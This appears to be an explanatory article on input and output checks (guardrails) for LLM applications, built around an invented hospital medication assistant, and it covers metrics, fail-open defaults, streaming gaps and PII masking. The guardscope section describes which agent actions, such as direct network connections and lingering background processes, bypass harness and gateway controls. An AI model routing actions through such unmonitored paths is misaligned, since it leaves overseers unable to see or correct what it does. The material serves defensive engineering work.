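# Checks before and after a language model call: how they work and why they fall short of high-stakes assurance

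## What it means to check a model's input and output

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues the text it is given, using patterns learned from a very large body of text. An LLM application is ordinary software built around such a model for a particular task, such as customer-service chat or summarising contracts. For each request, the application combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), which set the task and its limits, with the user's request into one text. Many applications also search a collection of documents for relevant passages and add them for the model to use in its reply, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The application then sends the whole text to the model, a step known as the model call, and the model returns a reply.

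A check is any automatic test that an application runs on a language model's input or output. Product documents often call it a guardrail. One check might search the request for a patient's record number. Another might look for claims in the reply that none of the retrieved documents supports.

### Why developers work around the model

Changing the model is often the best way for a developer to fix behaviour they dislike, but most developers can't do it. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied teams that run LLM agents, applications in which the model carries out a task over several steps. Of 20 teams they interviewed, 17 used closed models, whose owners don't release the weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour). They also found that 70% of production agents relied on prompting an off-the-shelf model without adjusting its weights.

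Some providers sell fine-tuning, further training on the customer's own examples, but that option is shrinking. In May 2026, OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and from 6 January 2027 no OpenAI customer will be able to start a new training job. Providers also retire models. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and Pan and colleagues met teams that kept old models running because newer ones broke their workflows. A check outside the model can stay in place when the model is replaced, although its error rates may change.

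An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has more freedom, because it can retrain the model. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital that hosted such a model itself for its clinicians. In five months, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with the assistant. Even if the hospital retrained its model, checks would still be useful, because training only shifts what a model tends to produce, while a check inspects each reply before it reaches someone.

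### A hospital assistant

Suppose a hospital offers discharged patients an assistant that uses leaflets and discharge notes to answer their medication questions. Two health networks in New Brunswick, Canada, launched something similar in October 2026, as EconoTimes reported in *New Brunswick Health Networks Add AI Answers to Patient Care Apps* (2026). One network says its answers cite resources approved by clinical teams.

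Edith Marlowe, an invented patient, takes apixaban, a medicine that slows blood clotting. One afternoon she types: "I'm Edith Marlowe, born 3 April 1951, record number 7730182. I tune church bells and was up a tower all morning, so I missed my 8 o'clock apixaban. Do I take two tonight? And what can I take for a sore shoulder?" Her name and record number identify her directly, and her birth date and trade together would too, since few people born that day tune bells.

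The application's search finds a passage in a real leaflet, NHS England's *patient information leaflet apixaban* (2023). According to the passage, a patient who misses a dose should take it when they remember and take the next one at the usual time. The passage ends: "The dose should not be doubled to make up for a missed dose." It doesn't mention painkillers. The NHS's current web page, *how and when to take apixaban*, gives the same advice and warns that an extra dose can be dangerous.

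The model's reply reads: "Take the missed tablet now and your next one at the usual time. Don't take two together to catch up. For your shoulder, ibuprofen is fine."

The leaflet passage supports three of the reply's four claims, but the fourth is wrong. NHS's *Cautions with other medicines* tells patients on apixaban to avoid ibuprofen unless a doctor has agreed to it, because it makes bleeding more likely. They can take paracetamol instead. The reply could therefore injure Marlowe, even though it is polite, answers both her questions and mostly agrees with its source.

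### Before the call and after it

A pre-execution check runs on the request, and on any retrieved text, before the application calls the model. Such a check can strip out Marlowe's name and record number. A post-execution evaluation checks or scores the reply, either before the user sees it or later from logs. Products divide the stages slightly differently. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails library lists a "preflight" stage before the call, an "input" stage that runs at the same time as the call, and an "output" stage on the generated text. An "input" check can still hold back the reply, but by then the model's provider has already received the patient's name.

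For a patient, the most important difference among post-execution evaluations is whether they can stop a reply or only score it. The practitioner's guide *What's the difference between guardrails & evaluators?* (hamel.dev) uses "guardrail" for checks that run before a reply reaches the user. These typically take milliseconds, and when one fires, the application can redact the text, refuse, or generate a new reply. Evaluators run afterwards and leave the original answer unchanged. They feed dashboards and regression tests, and can use slower, heavier methods. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides the uses of safety classifiers into "online" filtering of live traffic and "offline" work on datasets and logs, and suggests that a developer might run a small model live and a larger, slower one offline. But Grafana, which sells monitoring software,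 uses "online evaluation" for scoring live production traffic, so a hospital can't tell from the word "online" alone whether a check can stop a reply.

If the hospital scores its replies overnight, the score may well flag the ibuprofen sentence, but Marlowe will already have read it at two in the afternoon. The score can still help protect the next patient. Yuksel found that clinicians volunteered less feedback once the assistant had become routine, and took this as a reason to add automated monitoring.

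### From content filters to toolkits

These checks developed from the filters that websites apply to user posts. One well-known filter, the Perspective API, scores comments for toxicity and similar qualities. François and colleagues recall that its early versions rated comments as more toxic when they contained words like "Muslim" or "gay", because those words often appeared in abusive text in the training data.

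*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) explains why these filters, the obvious first choice when chat assistants spread, worked badly. The filters did not distinguish between judging a user, who mostly asks for things, and judging an assistant, which mostly supplies them. Each enforced one fixed policy, and the underlying models were small. Developers could reach them only through a provider's interface, so they could not retrain them. The paper's alternative, which Meta released in December 2023, is a language model of seven billion parameters, fine-tuned on part of a set of about 14,000 labelled prompts and responses. It takes the policy as part of its input, and developers can switch it from classifying requests to classifying replies by rewording the instructions.

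Two months earlier, Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) at NVIDIA had published *NeMo Guardrails*, a toolkit for the software around the model. The paper contrasts "embedded" rails, which are trained into a model, with "programmable" rails, which a developer writes and can change at any time. The toolkit acts as a proxy between the user and the model. It can screen the request, screen the reply, and check whether the retrieved evidence entails the reply, meaning that the reply must be true if the evidence is. It does this last check by asking a language model for a yes or no answer.

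On a balanced set of harmful and helpful prompts, screening both request and reply with gpt-3.5-turbo blocked close to 99% of the harmful ones, compared with 93% without rails. It also blocked 2% of the helpful ones. The entailment test was right about 80% of the time. The toolkit's own developers reported these results for 2023 models and advised against relying on the toolkit alone for safety. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes a later service that builds on the toolkit and can also apply its rules when an agent calls an outside tool.

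### How a check reaches its verdict

The simplest checks are fixed rules. A pattern that matches any run of seven digits will find "7730182" every time, at almost no cost.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples. Llama Guard is one such classifier. Its output begins with "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability it gives to that word serves as a score.

A model judge is a general-purpose language model that a developer has prompted with written criteria. According to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the British government's chat service sends each drafted answer to an LLM with a list of rules, and the LLM returns either a clean verdict or the numbers of the rules that the answer broke. The line between judges and classifiers is blurry, since the classifier Llama Guard is also a language model that reads its policy as text. The difference is that classifiers are trained for the task. *Fence*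 (2026) found that small models trained on synthetic examples beat prompted LLMs at detecting off-topic requests and prompt injection (text that tries to override the developer's instructions), though it tested them only on one firm's internal financial applications.

Finally, a check can use logical proof to determine whether a reply complies with a policy written in a formal language. Redpanda, a data-infrastructure vendor, includes such a check in its product. The check reports its findings but never blocks a reply.

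Checks can also be sorted by what they return. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates detectors into those that label a text, those that extract pieces of it, and those that compare it with reference material. But how a check reaches its result matters more for judging how far anyone can rely on it.

A heuristic check relies on patterns or learned correlations that usually hold, with no proof that it catches every case. Some vendors use the word more narrowly; Grafana, for example, applies it to deterministic rules. Classifiers and model judges are entirely heuristic. DeLuca and colleagues criticize Llama Guard for this, because its results depend on how well the model interprets the risk categories.

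A fixed rule can also be a heuristic when judged by its purpose. The seven-digit rule enforces its pattern perfectly, but the hospital uses it to remove record numbers. It misses a record number that a patient types as "77 30 182", and it flags a seven-digit phone number.

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) examine whether better engineering could eliminate a guard's errors entirely. They consider an idealised model that can produce any finite string, and call a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They prove that an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can take any string and always finish with the right answer on whether the policy forbids it.

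If an algorithm can decide whether any given string is forbidden, it can serve as an exact guard. Conversely, suppose an exact guard exists. Given any string, we can try prompts and random seeds in a fixed order until the model produces that string. The search must end because the model can produce every string. Applying the guard to the result then determines whether the string is forbidden, so the search and the guard together form the algorithm. It follows that for an undecidable policy, every guard is wrong about infinitely many strings. If a guard were wrong about only finitely many, we could correct it with a list of those strings, and the corrected guard would decide the policy.

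A program can always check whether a text contains a phrase from a banned list, so that policy is decidable. A policy that forbids exactly the false statements of arithmetic is undecidable, meaning that no program can judge every case correctly. The same is true of a policy that forbids programs based on what they would do when run.

The theorem does not rule out an exact guard for a real model. A real model stops at some maximum length, so its set of possible outputs is finite, and an exact guard for a finite set exists in principle, even if nobody knows how to build it. Amer and colleagues also stress that their result sets no minimum on a guard's average error, so it does not show that a check on medication advice must fail often. Such a check is heuristic because nobody has written down, in a form that a program can test, which replies are unsafe for a 75-year-old woman on apixaban. The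 check has to use a stand-in, such as agreement with the leaflet. Proof has the same problem, because it covers only the policy as written, which may leave out whatever harms her.

### Counting the mistakes

Heuristic checks make mistakes, so developers run them on examples that people have already labelled and count the errors. Suppose the hospital's pharmacists review 1,000 past replies and find an unsupported claim in 100 of them. The hospital then runs its check on the same replies.

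| | Unsupported claim | No unsupported claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check flags the reply | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Check passes the reply | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real problems that the check catches, here 80% (80 of 100). Precision is the share of flagged items that are real problems, here 64% (80 of 125). The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the check flags, here 5% (45 of 900).

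F1 folds precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / 1.44 ≈ 0.71

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is low when either is low. A check that flagged all 1,000 replies would have perfect recall but a precision of 10%, for an F1 of about 0.18. F1 also gives missed problems and false alarms equal weight, which a hospital would not do.

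Many checks produce a score, and the developer picks a threshold, the score at which the check starts flagging items. OpenAI's *How to implement LLM guardrails* (2023), a programming tutorial, describes an assistant that may give general advice about cats and dogs but may not recommend breeds. A model judge scores each reply from 1 to 5 for breed recommendations, and the application blocks any reply that scores 3 or more. One test question, which was meant to be allowed, asked for advice for a new dog owner. The reply scored 3, so the application blocked it. The tutorial does not include the blocked reply, so a reader cannot tell whether the judge was wrong or the assistant had named a breed. A threshold of 4 would have let that reply through, along with every genuine breed recommendation that scored 3.

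## How checks are placed in a working application

After Edith Marlowe asks about her missed apixaban, several programs handle the text before a reply appears on her screen, and a developer can put a check at almost any point along the way. *Spyre-Accelerated Retrieval-Augmented Generation on IBM LinuxONE*, by two IBM engineers (Bokkasam and D, 2026), describes a complete RAG application for organisations that handle regulated data. The hospital could build its assistant on much the same plan.

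### One request, step by step

Marlowe logs in and sends her message. In the IBM design, a gateway (a program that all requests pass through) first confirms who the user is. A validation service then enforces a length limit, looks for prompt-injection patterns and masks personal data such as account numbers. These steps add a millisecond or two. The hospital's version would replace Marlowe's name, birth date and record number with placeholders, so the application must use her login, not her message, to determine whose discharge note to fetch.

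Next, the application searches the leaflets and notes, which is where it should enforce access rules. Before building the prompt, the IBM application drops any passage that the user has no right to see, so the model never receives it. If the hospital searched every patient's notes and relied on an output check to remove other people's details, any detail the check missed would disclose part of someone's medical record.

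Retrieved text needs checking too. A discharge note might include a pasted letter from outside the hospital that could contain instructions aimed at the model. But products often skip retrieved text unless the developer marks it correctly. Microsoft asks developers using Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, to put retrieved documents between special tags so that Foundry can search them for hidden instructions and check whether they support the reply. Foundry's filters for harmful content check the latest user message.

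Amazon Bedrock is a similar service from Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, tagging a passage as the source for the groundedness check exempts it from all the other checks, including personal data detection, unless the developer adds a second tag. A developer who tags the discharge note for the groundedness check can therefore turn off several other checks on it without noticing.

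The application then calls the model. In the IBM design, the application compares each substantive claim in the reply with the retrieved passages and screens the text for toxicity and unauthorised advice. It checks again for personal data, because a model can copy a diagnosis out of a note. It sends Marlowe whatever passes these checks.

For every reply, the application also records the model version, the prompt template, the retrieved documents, the groundedness results and the time of each stage. If Marlowe took the ibuprofen and bled, the hospital could look up which leaflet the model was given and whether the check flagged the sentence.

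### What to do when a check fires

Suppose the groundedness check flags "For your shoulder, ibuprofen is fine" because the leaflet passage doesn't mention painkillers. The IBM application can silently remove an unsupported claim like this, label it "not verified", or send it to a human reviewer.

If the application silently removed the sentence about ibuprofen, Marlowe would have correct advice about her tablet but none about her shoulder, and she might well take the ibuprofen in her cupboard anyway. Removal can also delete good advice. If the model had written "avoid ibuprofen, take paracetamol", the same check would have removed a warning she needed, because the leaflet passage wouldn't have supported it any better. A label would preserve good advice, but it would also leave bad advice on the screen for Marlowe to judge, when she asked because she didn't know the answer. A pharmacist could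 correct the sentence, but Marlowe would have to wait and the hospital would have to pay the pharmacist's salary.

The check's flag rate gives a rough estimate of how many replies would reach the pharmacist. Bokkasam and D report that the check "catches roughly 12–15% of claims" in the unfiltered output of Granite 8B, an IBM model with eight billion parameters. This is the share of all claims that the check flagged, not its recall. They don't report how many unsupported claims it missed or how many of the flagged claims were fine. If the check flagged each claim independently at that rate, 40–48% of four-claim replies like Marlowe's would contain at least one flag. The true share would be lower if flags cluster in bad replies, as they probably do, and a better model should trigger fewer flags. There could still be far more flagged replies than a hospital pharmacy can review.

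Blocking the whole reply removes the ibuprofen sentence, but also the correct advice about the missed dose. The developer also has to decide what the patient sees instead. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that in the Azure OpenAI service, a blocked request reaches the application as an error code. A blocked reply usually arrives with no text and a marker giving the reason. Neither helps Marlowe unless the application turns it into a message such as "I can't answer this, please ring the pharmacy", with the number.

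Masking suits personal data because it leaves the rest of the text intact, but it does lose information. Masking Marlowe's birth date, for example, also hides her age, 75, from the model. Some products also can't mask every request. On certain routes through the AISIX gateway, according to its documentation page *Guardrail Behavior*, the built-in personal data check can't write the masked text back into the request, so the gateway forwards the original unchanged. The page advises developers to block such requests if the data must not be forwarded.

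The application can also ask the model to try again, which requires a second model call and a second round of checks. If the application supplies the same leaflet passage, the model still has no information about painkillers, so a new search would help more than a new draft. Repeated attempts also give bad replies more chances to get past the check. Suppose the model keeps producing unsupported claims and the check catches 80% of them, missing the rest at random. The chance that one gets through within three attempts is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

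### Order and delay

Developers usually put the checks that need the least compute first, so that a request that fails one never reaches the steps that need more. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends input checks for this purpose. The IBM application also uses a small classifier, with about 60 million parameters, to sort requests by type before they reach the large model. The classifier takes tens of microseconds. When its confidence is below 0.85, the application either asks the user to rephrase the request or rewrites it.

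Checks on the reply tend to take longer than checks on the request. Microsoft estimates that Foundry adds roughly 50–100 milliseconds at each point where it scans text, so scanning both the request and the reply adds 100–200 milliseconds. That delay is tolerable for an assistant that already takes a second or two to answer. A model judge requires another model call, which can add much more delay.

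Checks that don't depend on each other can run at the same time. The software blog post *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that the total delay is then that of the slowest check, not the sum. Three checks that take 40, 60 and 200 milliseconds add 300 milliseconds when run one after another, but 200 when run in parallel. Each added check still makes a slow response more likely. If each of the three is unusually slow on 5% of requests, independently of the others, about 14% of requests will wait for a slow check.

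Masking still has to finish before Marlowe's message goes to an outside model or checking service. The gateway vendor TrueFoundry cancels a model call in progress when an input check fails, but by then her name would already have been sent.

### Replies that arrive a few words at a time

Chat applications often stream their replies, showing the text as the model generates it. This makes the assistant feel faster, but the patient may read the beginning of a reply before any check has processed the end.

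AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two ways Bedrock can handle this. In the default, synchronous mode, Bedrock scans each chunk of text before sending it. In asynchronous mode, it sends chunks immediately, scans them in the background and blocks the rest of the reply once it finds a problem. The ibuprofen sentence comes at the end of Marlowe's reply, so there might be nothing left to block by the time the scan finished. Asynchronous mode also can't mask personal data.

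Other products make different compromises. NVIDIA's example configuration for its NeMo Guardrails toolkit checks the reply in chunks of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries 50 tokens over into the next chunk for context. It also sends tokens to the user before the check has finished. TrueFoundry skips output checks on streamed replies because those checks need the complete text. If a developer uses streaming there to make the assistant feel quicker, the patient reads replies that have had no output checks.

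For the hospital, the simplest solution is not to stream. Marlowe's reply is about 40 tokens long, and Bokkasam and D estimate that their hardware generates 50–150 tokens per second, so she would wait less than a second for the whole text, plus the time for the checks.

### When the check itself breaks

Checks sometimes crash or time out. The application can then either let the text through unchecked (failing open) or block it (failing closed).

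Azure OpenAI fails open, meaning that if its content filter is down or too slow, the request "still completes without content filtering", according to Microsoft. The application receives the normal success code, and the only sign of trouble is an error message in one field of the response. A developer can check for that message and withhold the reply, but one who doesn't know about it will show the patient unfiltered text. Google's agent platform also continues without screening when its screening service, Model Armor, is unreachable, according to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*.

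The integration software company MuleSoft chose the opposite default for its connection to Bedrock's checks. The connection waits five seconds for an answer and then rejects the request, unless the developer has chosen to fail open. TrueFoundry offers three settings. "Enforce" blocks the text if a check finds a violation or if the check itself breaks. "Enforce But Ignore On Error" blocks only violations. "Audit" blocks nothing and keeps a log, and TrueFoundry recommends starting there to see what the checks would have caught.

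Failures of this kind are likely to happen many at a time. According to tianpan.co, teams often give their checks a fraction of the computing capacity they give the main model, so a surge in traffic overwhelms the checks first. An application that fails open would then deliver most of its unchecked replies at its busiest times. For medication advice, failing closed is probably the better choice. It leaves Marlowe without an answer about her tablet, but she can ring a pharmacist.

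### Choosing categories and thresholds

Bedrock and Foundry both let a developer choose which kinds of harmful content to filter and set a level for each. Both call the levels "low", "medium" and "high", but the same word has nearly opposite effects in the two products.

| Setting | What Bedrock blocks | What Foundry flags |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Content classified as harmful with high confidence | Content of low severity and above |
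| Medium | Content classified with medium or high confidence | Content of medium severity and above |
| High | Content classified with low, medium or high confidence | Only content of high severity |

AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines the setting as the filter's strength, so "high" is the strictest, whereas in Microsoft's Foundry it is the severity at which the filter starts to act, so "high" is the most lenient. Microsoft labels its "low" setting "least restrictive", although by its own definition that setting flags the most.

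Bedrock's levels depend on how confident the classifier is that a text is harmful, whereas Foundry's depend on how severe the harm is. Bedrock could therefore block a mild but unmistakable insult even at its weakest setting, while Foundry would let it through at medium, the default according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*.

To set up a control in Foundry, a developer chooses a risk, one or more places to scan for it, and an action. For a model, the control can either attach the scan result to the text and let it through, or attach the result and block the text. Foundry's four severity scales cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Marlowe's ibuprofen sentence contains none of these, so no setting in the table is likely to stop it, and the hospital would have to rely on the groundedness check.

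Bedrock scores each reply for groundedness and relevance, and the developer sets a minimum between 0 and 0.99 for each score. AWS rules out a threshold of 1 because it would block everything. The older version of the check, Classic, lowers the score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and friendly phrasing. The newer version, Standard, allows for both, and AWS suggests 0.7 as a starting point for conversational uses. The same reply can score differently on the two versions, so a hospital that switched would have to retest its thresholds.

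### Text and actions that no check sees

Coverage is the share of an application's text and actions that reaches a check. If coverage is low, a check with perfect recall on everything it reads can still miss most of what the application does, and a developer can lose coverage without being alerted.

Suppose the hospital turns on groundedness checking for its model in Foundry, then later rebuilds the assistant as an agent that can also book calls with a pharmacist. Foundry doesn't yet support groundedness checks for agents, and Microsoft says an unsupported control has no effect on an agent. Foundry also doesn't scan the agent's calls to outside tools unless the developer adds controls for them.

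Another gap is that the AISIX gateway never screens file uploads, whatever checks the developer has attached, and *Guardrail Behavior* warns that the gateway's usage records don't show this. If Marlowe uploaded her discharge letter through the gateway, her record number would go out unmasked, even though the gateway would have masked it in a chat message.

Agents are harder to cover with checks because they act as well as write. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that carries out the model's instructions. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) examines which of an agent's actions pass through a control. It lists 15 paths by which an action can take effect, such as a call to a remote tool, a direct network connection, or a background process that keeps running after the agent has moved on. It then compares eight designs, ranging from no control, through gateways and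 checks inside the harness, to controls in the kernel, the core of the operating system. By its analysis, five of the 15 paths bypass every design that operates above the kernel, even if a developer combines all of those designs.

The researchers tested the designs with a fixed script of 15 actions, which covered four of the paths. They used no language model, so every run performed the same actions. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, and the researchers compared its record with each control's reports. An action counted as checked if it passed through the control, even if the control then made the wrong decision.

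In the design that combined checks in the harness with a gateway, the controls observed all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs and opening network connections directly, took effect unchecked. The kernel control, a research system called ActPlane, missed all seven tool calls and one of the other eight actions. Of the remaining seven actions, it allowed six and stopped one. A kernel control can in principle observe at least 13 of the 15 paths, but ActPlane monitors only certain kinds of event.

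The two sets of results suggest that running both controls would have left only one network message unchecked, though Toyoda and colleagues did not test that combination. The kernel control would still be poor at evaluating a program's activity, because it can detect that the program opened a patient's file but not what text the program took from it.

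## Finding and removing personal data before the call

Personal data, which product documents often call personally identifiable information (PII), is information that identifies a person. Direct identifiers, such as Edith Marlowe's record number, do this on their own, while indirect identifiers, such as her birth date or trade, do it in combination with other information. If the hospital uses an outside provider's model, its application has to find these details in her message and any discharge note it retrieves, and remove them before the call.

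### Patterns and checksums

The simplest detector is a regular expression, a formula that describes a pattern of characters. A regular expression for any run of 16 digits will find payment card numbers, but it will also match a 16-digit parcel number. A checksum can rule out most of these accidental matches. Card issuers choose the last digit of each card number so that the whole number passes the Luhn test:

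1. Starting from the right, double every second digit.
2. Subtract 9 from any result above 9.
3. Add up all the digits, doubled or not. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10.

In 4111 1111 1111 1111, doubling turns the 4 into 8 and seven of the 1s into 2s, which makes 22. The eight remaining 1s bring the total to 30, so the number passes. In 1234 5678 9012 3456, the doubled digits and the others each add up to 32. The total is 64, so this can't be a valid card number.

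A random string of digits passes the checksum one time in ten, so the test removes about 90% of accidental matches. But it also discards a real card number if the customer mistypes a digit, and it can't check a partial number, as in "my card ends in 4327". Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, describe a detector they built at Cisco that flags whatever a text presents as a card number and leaves the checksum to a later step. For Marlowe's record number, a checksum would help only if the hospital had included a check digit in its record numbers.

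### Names and nearby words

No pattern covers every name, so many detectors use named-entity recognition (NER). An NER model learns from labelled text to mark the words that refer to people, places, organisations or dates. Presidio, a widely used open-source toolkit from Microsoft, combines an NER model with regular expressions. It can also use context words to confirm a match. For example, a seven-digit number is probably a record number if it comes just after the words "record number".

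This combination works less well on informal writing. Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, examined 1,000 online tutoring sessions that the tutoring company had already run through a customised Presidio. The software had missed 159 names. The researchers reproduced the failures with invented examples. Presidio found the name in "hey Olivia" but not in "hey olivia", and in "Hi Alex," but not in the same greeting without the comma.

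It had also removed too much. Of the 4,648 messages it had altered, 65% contained redactions of harmless text. In one, it had apparently mistaken the decimals in the answer to a division for a driving licence number. The researchers never had the original messages, so they used a language model to judge from context what each redaction had hidden, and checked a sample of its work. On the repaired transcripts, Presidio had an F1 of 0.38, while a language model with instructions about the mathematical passages reached 0.82. The hospital could have the same problem, because medication questions also contain many harmless numbers, such as doses and times of day.

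### Token classifiers

A token classifier assigns a label to every token in a text, taking the surrounding tokens into account. In April 2026, OpenAI released one called Privacy Filter, which anyone can download. OpenAI says it can run locally, so the hospital could mask the personal data in Marlowe's message on its own machines.

The *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the filter works. The developers started with a small model that generated text, replaced its last layer so that it chooses labels instead of next words, and let it use up to 128 tokens on either side of the one it is labelling. The filter recognises eight categories: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Within each category, a token can begin an item, continue it, end it, or be the whole item. That makes 32 classes,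 and a 33rd covers everything that isn't personal data.

Choosing the likeliest class for each token separately can produce nonsense, such as a name that begins but never ends. Privacy Filter therefore uses the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the best-scoring sequence of labels among those that obey the rules. Suppose the model assigned these invented probabilities to Marlowe's name:

| Token | Begins a name | Ends a name | Whole name | Not personal data |
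|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edith | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Marlowe | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The most likely label for the first word is "begins a name" and for the second is "not personal data", but the rules forbid that sequence. A two-word name scores 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.225, "Edith" alone as a name scores 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15, and no name at all scores 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10. The two-word name scores highest, so the application masks both words.

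Developers can adjust this step with six settings, which make the software more or less likely to start, continue or end an item. If a developer tripled the score for moving from one unmarked token to the next, the score for "no name at all" would rise to 0.30 and Marlowe's name would go to the provider. The opposite adjustment would catch more personal data but mask more harmless text.

Privacy Filter's recall also depends on nearby words. OpenAI tested the filter on about 3,500 short synthetic texts, some with a clue such as "my home landline number" and some without. Recall was 86% when the clue came just before the personal data, 71% when it came just after, and 58% when there was no clue. For phone numbers, the figures were 92%, 57% and 32%. Marlowe wrote "record number 7730182", which puts the clue first and is the easiest arrangement. A phone number is much harder to detect when a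 patient answers "which number should we ring?" with only the digits and the detector processes each message separately.

### Masking, substitution and restoring

Once the detector has marked the personal data, the application has to replace it. Masking uses placeholders, so Marlowe's message might begin, "I'm [NAME 1], born [DATE 1], record number [NUMBER 1]." Numbering the placeholders matters when a message mentions several people. If Marlowe asked about her own tablets and her husband's, identical placeholders could prevent the model from working out who takes what.

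The application keeps a table on the hospital's machines that links each placeholder to the original text. If the model's reply begins "Hello [NAME 1]", the application looks up the placeholder and replaces it with "Edith Marlowe" before she sees the reply. A simple lookup fails if the model doesn't copy the placeholder exactly. If it writes "Hello Name 1", for example, Marlowe sees that instead of her name.

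Substitution replaces personal data with invented details of the same kind, so "Edith Marlowe" might become "Joan Pellow". The text still reads naturally, and an outsider can't easily tell an invented name from a real one that the detector missed. Zhou and colleagues used substitution to make their tutoring transcripts readable again. But restoring the originals is harder, because the model may shorten the invented name to "Mrs Pellow". Substitution can also change the medical facts. If the application replaced Marlowe's birth date with one in April 1991, the model would give advice for a woman of 35 instead of 75.

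The best replacement for her birth date is probably "aged 75", which keeps what the model may need and identifies her far less precisely. To do this automatically, software has to work out which personal details matter to the question. *PII-Bench* (Shen, 2026) found that current models detect basic personal data adequately but are much worse at judging which details matter, particularly when a text involves several people.

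### Why the same detector gets such different scores

OpenAI reports an F1 of 0.96 for Privacy Filter on PII-Masking-300k, a large collection of synthetic texts in six languages. Privacy Filter scored much lower in other tests. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) tested it on 32 benchmarks, including SPY, a collection of synthetic medical consultations and legal questions. *GLiNER2-PII* (Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney, 2026) also used SPY, to compare Privacy Filter with the team's own detector. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested Privacy Filter on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages.

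| Test | Tester | What counts as correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k | OpenAI | Each token | 0.960 |
| PII-Masking-300k | OpenAI | Each whole item | 0.926 |
| SPY, medical and legal | OpenAI | Each token | 0.545 |
| SPY, medical | Uppala | Exact item | 0.464 |
| SPY, medical | Zaratiana and colleagues | Exact item and type | 0.386 |
| REDACT | Vats and colleagues | Any overlap, same type | 0.512 |
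| REDACT | Vats and colleagues | Exact item and type | 0.171 |

On SPY, Zaratiana and colleagues measured Privacy Filter's precision at 0.27 for the medical texts and 0.25 for the legal ones. By that measure, about three-quarters of what it flagged was wrong.

Part of the variation comes from which categories are scored. For PII-Masking-300k, OpenAI translated the dataset's labels into Privacy Filter's eight categories and left out those with no counterpart. REDACT has 51 categories, including some that Privacy Filter has no label for, such as religion and job title. When Vats and colleagues gave all 51 categories equal weight, Privacy Filter's F1 fell from 0.512 to 0.254.

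The matching rule matters even more for REDACT. If a detector marks "Edith" but not "Marlowe", the overlap rule counts the name as found, although the surname still goes to the provider. If it marks "I'm Edith Marlowe", it hides the whole name, but exact matching counts this as both a missed name and a false alarm. Vats and colleagues scored the same output from Privacy Filter under both rules, and its F1 was two-thirds lower under the exact rule. A hospital would learn more from a simpler figure, the share of identifying words left in the text after masking.

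Datasets also differ in what they label. SPY labels only information about the person asking the question. If Marlowe wrote "my daughter Ruth sorts my tablets", a detector that flagged "Ruth" would lose precision on SPY, but the hospital would want the name masked. So Privacy Filter's precision of 0.25 to 0.27 probably understates how well it would work in a hospital.

OpenAI found that training Privacy Filter further on a tenth of SPY's training texts raised its token F1 from 0.545 to 0.962, which suggests that most of its earlier errors came from not knowing the dataset's conventions. In Uppala's tests, a different model, XLM-RoBERTa, reached an F1 of only 0.477 after training on all the medical training texts, although Uppala scored whole items instead of tokens.

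A benchmark can make every detector look bad if it labels the wrong things as personal data. *PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) merged ten public datasets and tested eight systems, not including Privacy Filter. Presidio did best, with an F1 of 0.14. But 873 of the 3,383 labelled items in the test are figures from company accounts, such as revenue and earnings per share, so a detector that correctly ignores them is marked as missing 873 items.

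### Changing only the labels

To measure the effect of label policy, Hsu and Berlin had GPT-5 Mini relabel every text in two public test sets, AI4Privacy and Nemotron-PII, according to written definitions of 12 categories. The definitions require some evidence for the category. For example, AI4Privacy's original labels mark a passport number in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" The new labels don't, because nothing in the sentence indicates a passport number.

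In five of AI4Privacy's categories, 59% to 86% of the texts with a label in either set had a label only in the original set. Words that name the category, such as "passport", appeared in 54% of the texts with a label in both sets, but in only 0.24% of those with a label only in the original set.

The researchers then compared four detectors, including Privacy Filter. They used 100,000 real chatbot conversations to set the thresholds so that each detector wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of them for each category. Real conversations are a useful test because they contain little personal data and plenty of harmless text. Hsu and Berlin argue that detectors with good benchmark scores can still flag far too much harmless traffic, citing as evidence PII-TRACE, a 2026 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues based on conversations with language models.

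With the thresholds fixed, Cisco's detector had 92% recall on the social security numbers in AI4Privacy when scored against the new labels, but 24% against the original ones. Its output was identical in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the labels.

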